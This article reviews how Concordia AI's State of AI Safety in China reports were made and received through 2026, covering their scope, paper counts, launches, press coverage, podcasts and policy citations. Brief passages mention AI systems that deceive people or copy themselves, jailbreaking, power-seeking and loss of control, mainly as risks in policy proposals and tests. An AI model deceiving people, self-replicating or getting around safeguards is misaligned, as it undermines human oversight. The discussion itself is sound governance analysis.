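# The reception of Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports, 2023 to 2025

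## What the three reports said and how they were made

*The State of AI Safety in China* is a series of English-language reports on how Chinese researchers, companies, officials and the public deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, publishes the series. The first edition came out on 23 October 2023, the second on 14 May 2024, and the third in July 2025, around the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China's flagship AI event. Concordia AI announced a 2026 edition, with a companion website, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026.

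Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. He and Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the second edition, discussed the work on the Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The host, Wendell Wallach, introduced Tse as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a member of a consultative network for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Ng, who studied in London and Beijing, was also helping to write the international scientific report on AI safety that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

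The authors said in the 2023 edition that they wrote it because foreign understanding of Chinese thought and action on AI safety was limited and they knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field. Ng was more pointed on the podcast, saying that after the launch of ChatGPT some influential voices described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), Tse's op-ed for *Time*, called that view wrong and dangerous. The publisher therefore had a position on the question that the series investigates.

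Concordia AI also works in the field it surveys. In the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) disclosed that the organisation had taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They added that none of this work related to the report and that no government or political group funds or controls the organisation. Concordia AI also held the post of deputy chief expert on a safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed association whose projects the same edition reviews. Its ties to the field have since grown. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is on its own list of leading safety labs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, has co-authors from the Chinese developer Z.AI.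 These connections probably give Concordia AI better information than an outsider would have. They matter more for its judgements about how seriously a company or an official takes safety than for its counts of public papers, which anyone can check.

### Scope and the word *anquan*

All the findings depend on two decisions about scope. The first edition concentrated on what it called frontier AI risks, and Zhou and colleagues defined the boundary of frontier AI in the second. They took their focus from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and sorted AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do. "Frontier AI" covers highly capable general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as the weakest examples, and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold as narrow, low-risk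 systems, and GPT-3 as too weak. Zhou and colleagues also left out lethal autonomous weapons, to keep to non-military risks.

The other decision was how to handle the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Chinese documents on 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) may refer to either or both. Zhou and colleagues used "safety" for protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accidents or misuse, and "security" for protection of the systems themselves against attack. They covered safety and excluded the protection of model weights, data and buildings. They kept subjects that belong to both: the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of models against hostile inputs. Where a Chinese text was ambiguous, they translated the term as "AI safety/security".

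The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and the choice of English word can make a routine document look like a sign of concern about catastrophe, or the reverse. The Communist Party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that sets domestic goals roughly once every five years, called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, pointed out that the official English translation used "safety", although translations of some earlier documents had used "security".

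### The three editions

The 2023 edition covers six subjects in about 160 pages: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert opinion, the conduct of AI labs and public opinion. It concluded that the Chinese state had built powerful regulatory tools that it did not yet use against frontier risks but could, including a registry of algorithms and a safety and security review for certain AI functions. A group of experts had already drafted a national AI law that would build on the registry to require licences for riskier uses. Ethics reviews of research were also coming into force, although it was not yet clear how they would work. The report also noted President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced the month the report came out, and warned that international cooperation would depend on the choice of forum, because China clearly preferred the United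 Nations.

The first edition recorded a quick change in research and opinion. At least thirteen notable labs had put out preprints on AI safety within a year. Many worked on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and some had done internationally notable work on robustness. None of the safety evaluations the authors found concentrated on dangerous capabilities. Chinese experts, who had seldom spoken of frontier risks before 2020, now debated them at major conferences, and several had signed the international open letters of 2023. The authors called companies' approach to frontier risks largely passive, and the tests companies had made public dealt mostly with truthfulness and toxic content. The surveys of public opinion were old, small and imprecise, and the authors drew only weak conclusions from them.

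The second edition, a deck of 107 slides, covered the months since October 2023. Zhou and colleagues reported that technical research had changed the most (see the paper count below). In diplomacy, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued a joint statement on AI with France and agreed to talks with the United States, which opened in Geneva on the day the deck appeared. They saw these steps as signs that the major powers' views were increasingly converging. But of the eight unofficial and semi-official dialogues on AI that they counted between China and Western countries since 2022, only two were mainly about frontier safety.

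The report found less movement in domestic policy. China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months, and its top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety or security, without evident attention to frontier risks. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 completed a national standard on generative AI that mentioned deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks, but set no concrete measures against them. Its numerical requirements are about content. For example, a developer must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data and find 96 per cent of them compliant. The report divided Chinese policy into levels to distinguish such documents from laws. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), a talk based on the report, Ng presented these levels as running from binding regulations to softer, voluntary measures.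 A reader who ignores them can easily mistake a sentence in a technical standard for a commitment by the state.

The report was again most critical of companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had each described safety measures for new models, mainly training them to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but none had reported tests for frontier risks. DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as the ultimate aim but discussed no safety benchmark. Ant Group claimed that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, which Zhou and colleagues said they could not verify. They found one new opinion poll, in which 63 per cent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the sample were under 35, and the pollsters had not defined "loss of control".

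The third edition covers May 2024 to June 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the Shanghai conference. That period included the Third Plenum, a TC260 governance framework that discussed biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, and voluntary safety commitments by seventeen Chinese companies in December 2024. Tse's op-ed cited other developments from the same months to argue that safety had become a political priority. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, and the state had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. However, "AI standards" is a broad category, and the February 2024 example shows how little a standard may require on frontier risks.

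For the third edition, Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) treats this as evidence of a persistent gap between voluntary commitments and practice. However, the figure counts only developers that published results, and others may have run tests privately. The same paper notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without releasing the results. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any tests.

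Over the three editions, the type of evidence on companies changed more than its quality improved. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI gave up on describing internal safety practices, citing limited transparency, and instead covered public pledges, industry associations and executives' statements. An official website later listed 43 common practices for carrying out the December 2024 commitments, but Concordia AI found the entries still rather generic. The organisation has since begun to test models itself. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from fifteen developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

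### Counting papers and research groups

The easiest figure to repeat from the 2024 edition is its count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Zhou and colleagues collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024, including those to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially and which studied frontier models, in practice large models or AI models for scientific research. The average rose from 6 papers a month over the first seven months to nearly 15 over the next six, or from roughly 40 papers in the earlier period to 90 in the later one. The total was small enough for the authors to publish the collection as an open database.

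They then used the database to identify "key" research groups. They called the last two or three people listed on each paper anchor authors, since senior researchers who guided the work usually appear there. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more of the papers.

As a result, the list of groups shrank from thirteen in October 2023 to eleven. Five groups dropped off for lack of recent relevant papers. Two at Tsinghua University became one entry because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both. The four new entries were ByteDance's Responsible AI team and labs at Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua. The authors attributed the decline to a much higher bar for inclusion and said their data showed more Chinese groups taking an interest in safety. The two totals come from different rules, so comparing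 them doesn't show whether the field was growing or shrinking.

In its review of 2024, with the database extended to mid-December, Concordia AI reported averages of about 7 papers a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024. It said the steady rate during 2024 might mean that interest had levelled off. Compared with the earlier averages, this suggests that most of the rise came around the start of 2024. In mid-2025, Tse wrote that the volume of such papers had more than doubled over the past year. Both statements can be true if output jumped again in early 2025 or if his comparison reached back into 2023. The series is so short that the growth rate depends heavily on the starting month.

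The number of key groups rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main focus, since total output had held steady. The rise may also reflect the database's growth from about thirteen months of papers to about twenty. If the three-paper threshold applied to the whole database, some labs would have reached it without publishing any faster.

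The counts show fairly well that Chinese researchers were publishing more on these subjects in 2024 than in 2023, and which subjects they chose. Alignment, meaning work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it beneficial, was the most common. Interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, was rare, partly because the database leaves out work on smaller models, which much Chinese interpretability research uses. This exclusion probably makes the total too low for safety research as a whole. But for readers interested mainly in catastrophic risk, the range of topics inflates the total, because a method for watermarking text counts the same as a benchmark that tests models for power-seeking.

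"Chinese" is a loose label here too. The list of key groups includes Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company. The ByteDance team is on the list because of researchers who were working in the United States, as Zhou and colleagues mention in a note to their map of the groups.

The counts also do not measure quality. Concordia AI tried to estimate it from the anchor authors' records, and found that eight of the eleven groups had someone with a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or a place in a Stanford ranking of the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. It acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and lag behind events. For example, a researcher's citations in computer vision are weak evidence of the quality of their first paper on deceptive models. The monthly averages also do not show whether safety was taking up a larger part of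 Chinese AI research. That would require the growth of all Chinese papers on large models over the same months, and a comparison with the United States would require an American count made by the same rules.

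## Launches, briefings and summit events

Each edition of the series has come out within about ten days of a major international meeting on AI: the Bletchley summit in 2023, the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and the World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026. Most of the record of these launches comes from Concordia AI's own newsletter and the slides of the second edition. The outside evidence is mainly a podcast, a talk that another organisation hosted, and two links in a newsletter about Chinese AI. Concordia AI also spoke at or hosted many events that were not about the reports. Those events are evidence of the organisation's standing, but only indirect evidence of interest in the reports.

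### The first edition and Bletchley

Concordia AI wrote the first edition mainly for readers outside China. Tse told the Carnegie Council that Chinese experts followed the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's alignment research daily, while foreign experts often knew very little about similar work in China. He thought this gap mattered especially in the summer of 2023, when British experts and policymakers were debating whether to include China in the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI argued publicly for including China and proposed that governments try to agree on a shared statement about frontier risks.

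The report came out on 23 October, after that summer's debate and nine days before the summit opened. It could serve as background for people going to Bletchley, but it can hardly have determined whether Britain invited China. It was long for a briefing document, at about three times the 50 pages the authors had expected. Concordia AI postponed an issue of its fortnightly newsletter because of the release.

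Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* lists Tse among the non-governmental Chinese participants at the summit, along with representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. It does not mention him distributing the report there. Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote in the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* that Tse had shared the report with other attendees, but they did not say how many received it or whether any were officials.

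China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration. Tse said on the podcast that he was very glad to see this, but he did not attribute it to the report. The timing gives little reason to do so, since Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui referred at the opening plenary to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced on 18 October, five days before the report came out.

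On 29 October, Concordia AI released a different report, in Chinese, on the risks, safety and governance of large frontier models. It did so at a Boao Forum for Asia event where Tse was moderating a session on AI-generated content. The two releases came six days apart and are easy to confuse. Chinese readers got an article about the English report. Tse said many colleagues and collaborators in China appreciated the effort, and that the authors had consulted Chinese experts to check that the report was accurate and complete.

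On 9 December, Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier AI safety at a conference organised by Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia AI (2023) called the conference arguably the most significant in China on AI governance. Chairing the session suggests that Concordia AI had good connections among the experts the report covers, but the session was not a launch or a briefing.

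### The briefings

By May 2024, Concordia AI had briefed more than a dozen organisations on the first edition. Zhou and colleagues named five, all based in the United States or Britain: the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which are research institutes in Washington; the AI developer Google DeepMind; the Frontier Model Forum, which leading American AI companies set up to work on safety; and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former British prime minister's policy organisation. None of the five is a government body, although the unnamed organisations may include some.

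The list is good evidence of Concordia AI's access. Tse and Ng were arguing that Western countries could cooperate with China on AI safety, and the five named organisations include both advisers to Western governments and groups that build frontier models or represent the companies that do. Making its case to them directly gives a Beijing organisation an advantage it would not have through publishing alone.

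The list is much weaker evidence of agreement or influence. A think tank may take a briefing because it doubts the argument, and an AI company may only want to know what its Chinese competitors are doing. Zhou and colleagues did not give dates or participants, describe any questions or objections, or say who proposed the meetings. The last omission matters because an organisation that asks for a briefing has probably shown more interest than one that accepts an offer.

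Influence would be hard to isolate even with those details. Brookings, for example, has its own dialogue with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Concordia AI noted in its review of 2024 that the two had developed parallel glossaries of AI terms. If a later Brookings paper reached the same conclusions as the report, it could have drawn on that dialogue, on Concordia AI, or on neither.

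The newsletter reached a wider audience than the briefings. By May 2024, it had more than 700 subscribers, who Zhou and colleagues said came from AI labs, governments, think tanks and the media. Concordia AI did not publish how many people had downloaded or read the report.

### The second edition and Seoul

Tse and Ng discussed the second edition in their interview *The State of AI Safety in China*, which the Carnegie Council released on 9 May 2024, five days before the edition's publication. Ng said that Zhou was working on an update and previewed its finding on technical research. Tse shared another finding, that at least six local governments had issued policies on large models since the release of ChatGPT.

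The podcast is better evidence than the list of briefings, because anyone can hear what an outsider asked. Wallach had read the report and asked pointed questions about its scope, including the absence of military applications. He also warned that governments might have to get past their disagreements over autonomous weapons before they could do much joint research. But he was a friendly interviewer who had known Tse for many years, and he said unprompted that the United States had far less AI legislation than China.

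There was also a launch event, for which the evidence is a link in Jeffrey Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter*. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI for English-speaking readers. His 13 May issue linked to a "Spring 2024 Report Launch Event", and his 20 May issue linked to the report. The first link was probably an invitation, since it appeared a day before the report did. The links do not show who spoke or how many people came.

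The AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May, a week after the second edition appeared. Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited, and Tse spoke in the ministers' session. He proposed that governments agree on "red lines", meaning risks that the international community would find intolerable, such as AI systems that deceive people or copy themselves without human help. An international network covering every important centre of frontier development would continuously test models for early warning signs. If a model crossed a risk threshold, agreed protocols could require more safety research and human oversight until developers had proved the system safe. Tse also asked for the international scientific report on AI safety to cover chemistry and other hazardous fields in its section on dual-use science, which then dealt only with biology.

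Tse did not mention *The State of AI Safety in China* in his remarks, but he used some of the same evidence. To show that a testing network could include China, he said that at least one major government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded labs were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). The notes to the published remarks cite three works that also appear in the second edition: SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two papers on the misuse of AI in science. Within days of the report's release, ministers therefore heard the part of its case that supported cooperation, but not its criticism of Chinese companies for doing little about frontier risks.

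This gave Concordia AI more direct access to governments than any of the five named briefings, but the report was probably not the reason for it. Tse had attended the Bletchley summit only nine days after the first edition was published, so the organisation already had the standing to get into such meetings.

In July 2024, Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier AI safety and governance at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC). According to Concordia AI (2024), the speakers included Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance among the 107 at that year's conference, up from 10 of 133 in 2023. Its own forum was part of this wider programme and was not an event about the report.

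### Ng's talk on Chinese policy

Ng gave a talk explicitly based on the 2024 edition at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, which posted the transcript on 24 October 2024. She had little time and covered only Chinese policy, leaving out the report's sections on technical research, companies and public opinion.

Her main argument built on the first edition's point that China could apply its existing AI rules to frontier risks. Ng said that if regulators became worried that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could plausibly require developers to test for that in the safety self-assessments that are already part of registration. She presented this as a possibility, which leaves open whether regulators will want to do it.

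Ng was also cautious about new legislation, concluding that it was unclear how quickly a national AI law would advance. Two groups of Chinese experts had drafted such laws, with special requirements for systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. However, a senior official of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, had recently suggested a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and trying out policies locally.

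The talk also updated the report, since much of what Ng described had happened after May. She discussed the Third Plenum study materials, which Xi co-edited. They treat AI safety as a public safety and national security issue, alongside biological security and natural disasters, and refer favourably to European AI legislation and the international safety summits. Ng called the plenum's directive one of the strongest public signals that China's top leaders were concerned about AI safety.

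The standards she discussed differed in how they treated long-term risks. TC260's February 2024 document mentioned these risks, but the first draft of a national standard based on it, in May, did not specify them. The committee's later governance framework returned to them. This sequence suggested that officials were interested in frontier safety but had not yet turned that interest into testing requirements.

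FAR.AI's invitation shows that another organisation in the field wanted its audience to hear Concordia AI's analysis. The transcript contains no questions or replies, so it doesn't show how the audience received the analysis. Ng ended by referring listeners to the full report and offering to discuss it in office hours.

### Shanghai in 2025 and 2026

Concordia AI published the third edition fourteen months after the second. In between, it released a review of 2024 that covered five of the six subjects in the earlier reports, leaving out public opinion.

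The third edition came out at WAIC in July 2025, alongside a report on AI safety in Singapore, which Concordia AI described as the first comprehensive analysis of the subject, and a risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework was presented much more prominently than the survey. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, announced the wider safety programme it belongs to in a keynote at a plenary session, and a companion technical report tested 18 models against the framework's warning indicators. Concordia AI mentioned the third edition near the end of its newsletter on the conference, in a list for readers who might have missed it.

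Concordia AI also hosted an AI Safety and Governance Forum at the same conference, one of 16 forums on those subjects by its own count. Just before WAIC, Tse took part in a Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for leading Chinese and foreign scientists. He, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the meeting's closing statement, which called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, much as Tse had in Seoul.

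Concordia AI also co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its partners were the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Institute for AI International Governance. People from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations attended under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report came up. The subject was close to the warning tests and response protocols that Tse had proposed in Seoul. His policy proposals had thus found institutional partners in Britain, the United States and China, though this does not show how widely the report was read.

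On 14 July 2026, Concordia AI announced the report's fourth edition in less than three years, along with an interactive website. Three days later, it invited its newsletter readers to a forum on frontier and agentic AI safety at that year's WAIC in Shanghai. On 19 July, it launched the second version of its risk monitoring platform at the conference, which Xi attended for the first time. The timing shows that Concordia AI still plans its publications around the conference.

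## How journalists, newsletters and online readers used the reports

The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* names two media outlets that had covered the first edition, Politico and Sixth Tone, and one expert who had recommended it, Jeffrey Ding. The only evidence of the Politico coverage is Concordia AI's own mention of it, which gives no title or date, so the item could have been anything from a full article to a line in a newsletter.

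Ding's recommendation came first, in the ChinAI issue *The Long Road to Speech AI (part 2)*. It was published on 30 October 2023, a week after the report came out and two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Of the four links he shared, he marked only this one "must-read". He credited Concordia AI with a great effort to map the field, then quoted two passages from the executive summary, one on regulation and one on technical research. Both include caveats about how little this work yet dealt with frontier risks, but he left out the summary's criticism of companies.

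Ding's endorsement is meaningful because he translates Chinese writing on AI every week and was well placed to notice a poor survey. But it is only one sentence of praise in a list of links, and he did not examine any of the findings.

### The Sixth Tone article

The clearest example of the report's use in journalism is Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), published on 17 January in the "Voices & Opinion" section. Sixth Tone is an English-language online magazine in Shanghai. Observers of Chinese media generally describe it as state-owned, so it may have had an interest in presenting Chinese policy favourably. The article starts from the same complaint as the report, that foreigners misunderstand China's position because they believe the country is uninterested in AI risks. But it is not entirely favourable, and its subheading includes a call for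 more funding.

The article cites Concordia AI for three main points. The first is that interest in AI safety had clearly risen over the past year. As evidence, it describes measures in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu to promote large models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. Some of these measures also called for research into aligning AGI with human intentions, and Beijing wanted benchmarks for testing the safety of AI systems. (The article calls all four governments municipal, although Guangdong is a province.)

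The second point is about Beijing's weight in the industry. The city was home to almost half of China's large language models and led every other city in AI researchers and papers, so Concordia AI thought its measures might be a precursor to national policy. Sixth Tone kept the word "may" when it reported this forecast. As a reason for the forecast, Tse said on the Carnegie Council podcast that China has a long tradition of trying out policies locally before introducing them nationally. However, it is less clear which parts of Beijing's policies would spread. In the summary of its 2024 edition, Concordia AI described the policies of China's three biggest AI hubs as aimed primarily at faster development, though they also included provisions on ethics and testing.

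The third point, the least flattering to the government, is that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, either through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation or through government plans and pilots. Sixth Tone added that a grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation had been announced in December, after the report came out, and left open whether it marked a change.

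The article's best original evidence also concerns money. Fu Jie, an interpretability researcher and visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, estimated that he spent less than 30 per cent of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding, especially from industry. He said that many researchers were relying on their own motivation, and that people needed to know this work would not hold back their careers. He had noticed awareness rising among Chinese researchers over the year. His experience alone cannot establish how common the problem is, but it shows how the lack of grants, which Concordia AI had identified from public documents, affected someone doing the work.

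Ding told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear whether *anquan* means safety or security in policy documents and industry papers. Concordia AI had dealt with the same ambiguity when it set the scope of its reports. Ding thought that work on security could still help with the risks of more advanced systems, and gave the example of the algorithm registry, which regulators might later use for AGI. He also said that companies might avoid talking to each other about safety because they could reveal something about their own capabilities.

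Ding's comment on the registry matches one of the report's main findings, which he had quoted in his newsletter eleven weeks earlier. He is an expert on Chinese AI policy and may well have reached the view on his own, but a reader of the article could not know that he had also recommended the report. The other interviewees had connections to the report's publisher, Concordia AI. Ng worked there, and Fu, according to Concordia AI, sat on a panel that Tse moderated at the frontier safety session of 9 December 2023. These connections don't make the interviewees' statements wrong, but they mean that the article offers little independent confirmation of the report. The article also quotes nobody who doubted the report's picture of China.

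The article departs most from its source in its treatment of industry. Concordia AI had called companies' approach to frontier risks largely passive. Sixth Tone instead presented industry leaders as beginning to take safety seriously, based on proposals from November 2023. Lee Kai-Fu, a former president of Google China who had just launched an AI startup, wanted at least a fifth of AI researchers to work on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu executive, suggested devoting 10 per cent of capital to it. Both were calling for a general minimum, and the article does not report that Lee's company or any other had adopted one. Ng came closer to the report's criticism when she told the magazine that the most important next step was probably concrete action.

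### Readers of the executive summaries

The first edition was about 160 pages long and the second was 107 slides, so many people probably learned about the reports from their summaries. Two forum discussions show examples of this.

In October 2023, a reader posted the first edition's executive summary on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom are interested in AI risk, and remarked that the report looked quite informative. The post received no comments. The summary represented the report more fairly than the Sixth Tone article did, because it included the paragraph on passive companies and the warning that data on public opinion were poor.

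The second edition's summary was less complete. A commenter on another site where people debate AI risk used it in a discussion of how Chinese and American developers might approach AGI. The commenter called the report the best reference they had found, admitted they had not gone through it yet, and reproduced all nine points of the summary. They concluded that people in China did discuss AI safety, sometimes including human extinction, but that this discussion was much less prominent than the American one.

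That is a reasonable reading of the nine points in the summary of the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, but the summary omits one of the report's most critical findings, that none of the Chinese developers it reviewed had reported tests for frontier risks. The summary's only criticism of industry is that the trade associations' safety projects dealt mainly with content and data security. Readers who relied on it would have got a more favourable impression of Chinese companies than the full slides give.

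Another participant in the same discussion did open the report, and followed it to an essay by Yin Hejun, China's minister of science and technology. Concordia AI had summarised the essay as ambivalent, saying that Yin supported ethics rules and international cooperation but also described AI as a new focus of competition between great powers and said little about frontier safety. The reader, who did not know Chinese, ran the original through Google Translate and found only a few passing references to general AI. They inferred that the government wanted to speed up AI as it would any useful technology and did not believe much in superintelligence, but noted that some local governments had issued policies on AGI. In reply, someone else who did not know Chinese warned against relying on machine translation for such texts.

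This second reader used the report as an index to Chinese sources that outsiders would not otherwise find, which is probably the use that most helps public understanding. The reader also reached an independent conclusion, less enthusiastic than the message Tse and Ng were giving in interviews. These two discussions, among a handful of people, show how the summaries could circulate without the full text, but they are little evidence of how often that happened.

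### Interviews and the *Time* op-ed

Concordia AI reached larger audiences by presenting its findings directly. In a 59-minute Carnegie Council interview in May 2024, Wallach's questions gave Tse and Ng room to present most of the first edition. The Council's summary of the podcast, *The State of AI Safety in China*, stated without attribution that AI safety and governance is much more advanced in China than people generally appreciate, and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Ng had made this argument more cautiously in the interview, saying that the findings suggested China was more active than many Western commentators supposed, and that she therefore thought coordination was more feasible. The Council did add a disclaimer that the views were the speakers' own, but someone who read only the summary would have taken Ng's opinion for the Council's.

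Drawing on his time in China rather than on the report, Wallach also said he had noticed how sensitive officials at every level were to public concerns. He pointed to how quickly the government lifted its Covid-19 lockdowns once protests became vocal. Tse supported him with an example from AI policy. The April 2023 draft of China's rules on generative AI required developers to ensure that outputs were accurate and truthful. Companies considered this technically unfeasible because language models make things up, and after several months of consultation the government relaxed the requirement in the final version. The example is good evidence that Chinese regulators listen to industry, though in this case they responded by weakening a rule.

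Carnegie Council listeners heard about the government's motives mainly from the guests. Ng named three: social stability and control of content, economic growth, and a genuine concern about safety that she thought people often overlooked. As evidence of that concern, she cited an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, whose official summary called for paying attention to AGI and prioritizing the prevention of its risks. Wallach did not ask how an outsider could tell concern about safety from concern about stability. The question would have been useful because the same registry and security assessments serve both, and Tse had said that earlier rules concentrated on content and data. Ng also said that Chinese companies were more passive on frontier risks than Western ones. Wallach followed her overview by asking what "frontier" meant, and they did not discuss the point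 about companies further.

Tse's 2025 op-ed in *Time* is Concordia AI's own advocacy, written without an interviewer to question him. Its publication shows that *Time*'s editors thought the argument worth printing, but not that they had checked it. Tse does not name the reports in the opening paragraphs, which Concordia AI reposted in its newsletter, but his figure for the growth in Chinese safety papers is the kind that Concordia AI produces from its paper database.

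Most of the evidence in those paragraphs is about the state. Tse quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as saying at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Tse added that China's national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, and that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. The removals are evidence that regulators enforce their rules, but weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risks, because the numerical requirements described in Concordia AI's 2024 edition are about content. The same paragraphs leave out the 2025 edition's finding that few Chinese developers had published risk evaluations.

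About two months after the third edition, Nathan Labenz interviewed Tse for *Chinese AI*, an episode of his American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The show notes linked to all three editions and to the op-ed. Labenz said that at a conference he had recently attended in Berkeley, people including staff of leading AI developers based arguments on the premise that China would never slow down or did not care about safety. He introduced the interview as a way to counter that premise, and said that anyone who used claims about China to justify their own reckless plans should bear the burden of proof.

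Labenz supported this with two observations of his own. Chinese companies were releasing their models' weights and publishing their methods, and China had declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available. He thought a country racing to AGI above all else would have taken every chip it could get. But a government in such a race might also refuse American chips to build up its own chipmakers. Labenz said he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its politics.

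Tse drew directly on the third edition in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said Concordia AI had documented about 31 Chinese groups with several papers on AI safety, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. When Labenz asked why Chinese people seemed more optimistic about AI than Americans, Tse cited a survey focused on students in which around 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. Like the report, he cautioned that the samples were limited. He explained the optimism by pointing to his parents, who were born in Fujian around the 1960s and had seen China's income per person grow more than 140-fold in their lifetimes.

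Labenz then spent two weeks in China in July 2026, at his own expense, and reported on the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He began by conceding that the best American developers still protected their models and services better than Chinese developers did. He attributed most of the gap to OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought much of it would disappear if Chinese developers were compared with the rest of the American industry. (Anthropic sponsored the episode.) For this ranking he relied on Concordia AI's risk monitor, which by then compared 47 models, and on separate tests by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI of how easily users can get around models' safeguards.

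Labenz had agreed not to identify anyone he met, so most of the evidence his listeners could check came from published material, much of it Concordia AI's. Citing its database, he said that Chinese output had risen from a couple of safety papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, a more than tenfold increase. His 2023 figure looks low. The 2024 edition gave an average of 6 papers a month for roughly April to October 2023, which would make the increase about eight- to tenfold, though he may have been counting from the first months of that year, or the database may have changed. His figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries, 50 to a few hundred papers a month, was his own estimate.

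Even so, Labenz scrutinised Concordia AI's work more closely than any other journalist or podcaster in the record. He compared its data with another organisation's tests and his own observations from a visit, and gave a less favourable account of Chinese safeguards than he had in 2025. He also noted that Concordia AI publishes its model comparisons openly from China, in Chinese and English. Those comparisons rank Chinese models behind the American leaders, which is evidence against the suspicion that the organisation reports only what helps its argument.

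## Citations in policy research and government, and the disagreement over China's record

At least two policy papers cite *The State of AI Safety in China*. One uses the series to find Chinese institutions and look up facts. Tse and Ng's argument that cooperation with China is feasible is part of a wider dispute about whether Chinese statements on AI safety affect what the government and companies do.

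### Policy papers that cite the reports

Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) to help foreign AI safety institutes decide whom to approach in China. These institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, work on safety standards and cooperate with one another. Britain and the United States set up the first in late 2023. China had none when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the paper in October 2024, so Elmgren and Guest looked for government-linked Chinese organisations that did similar work.

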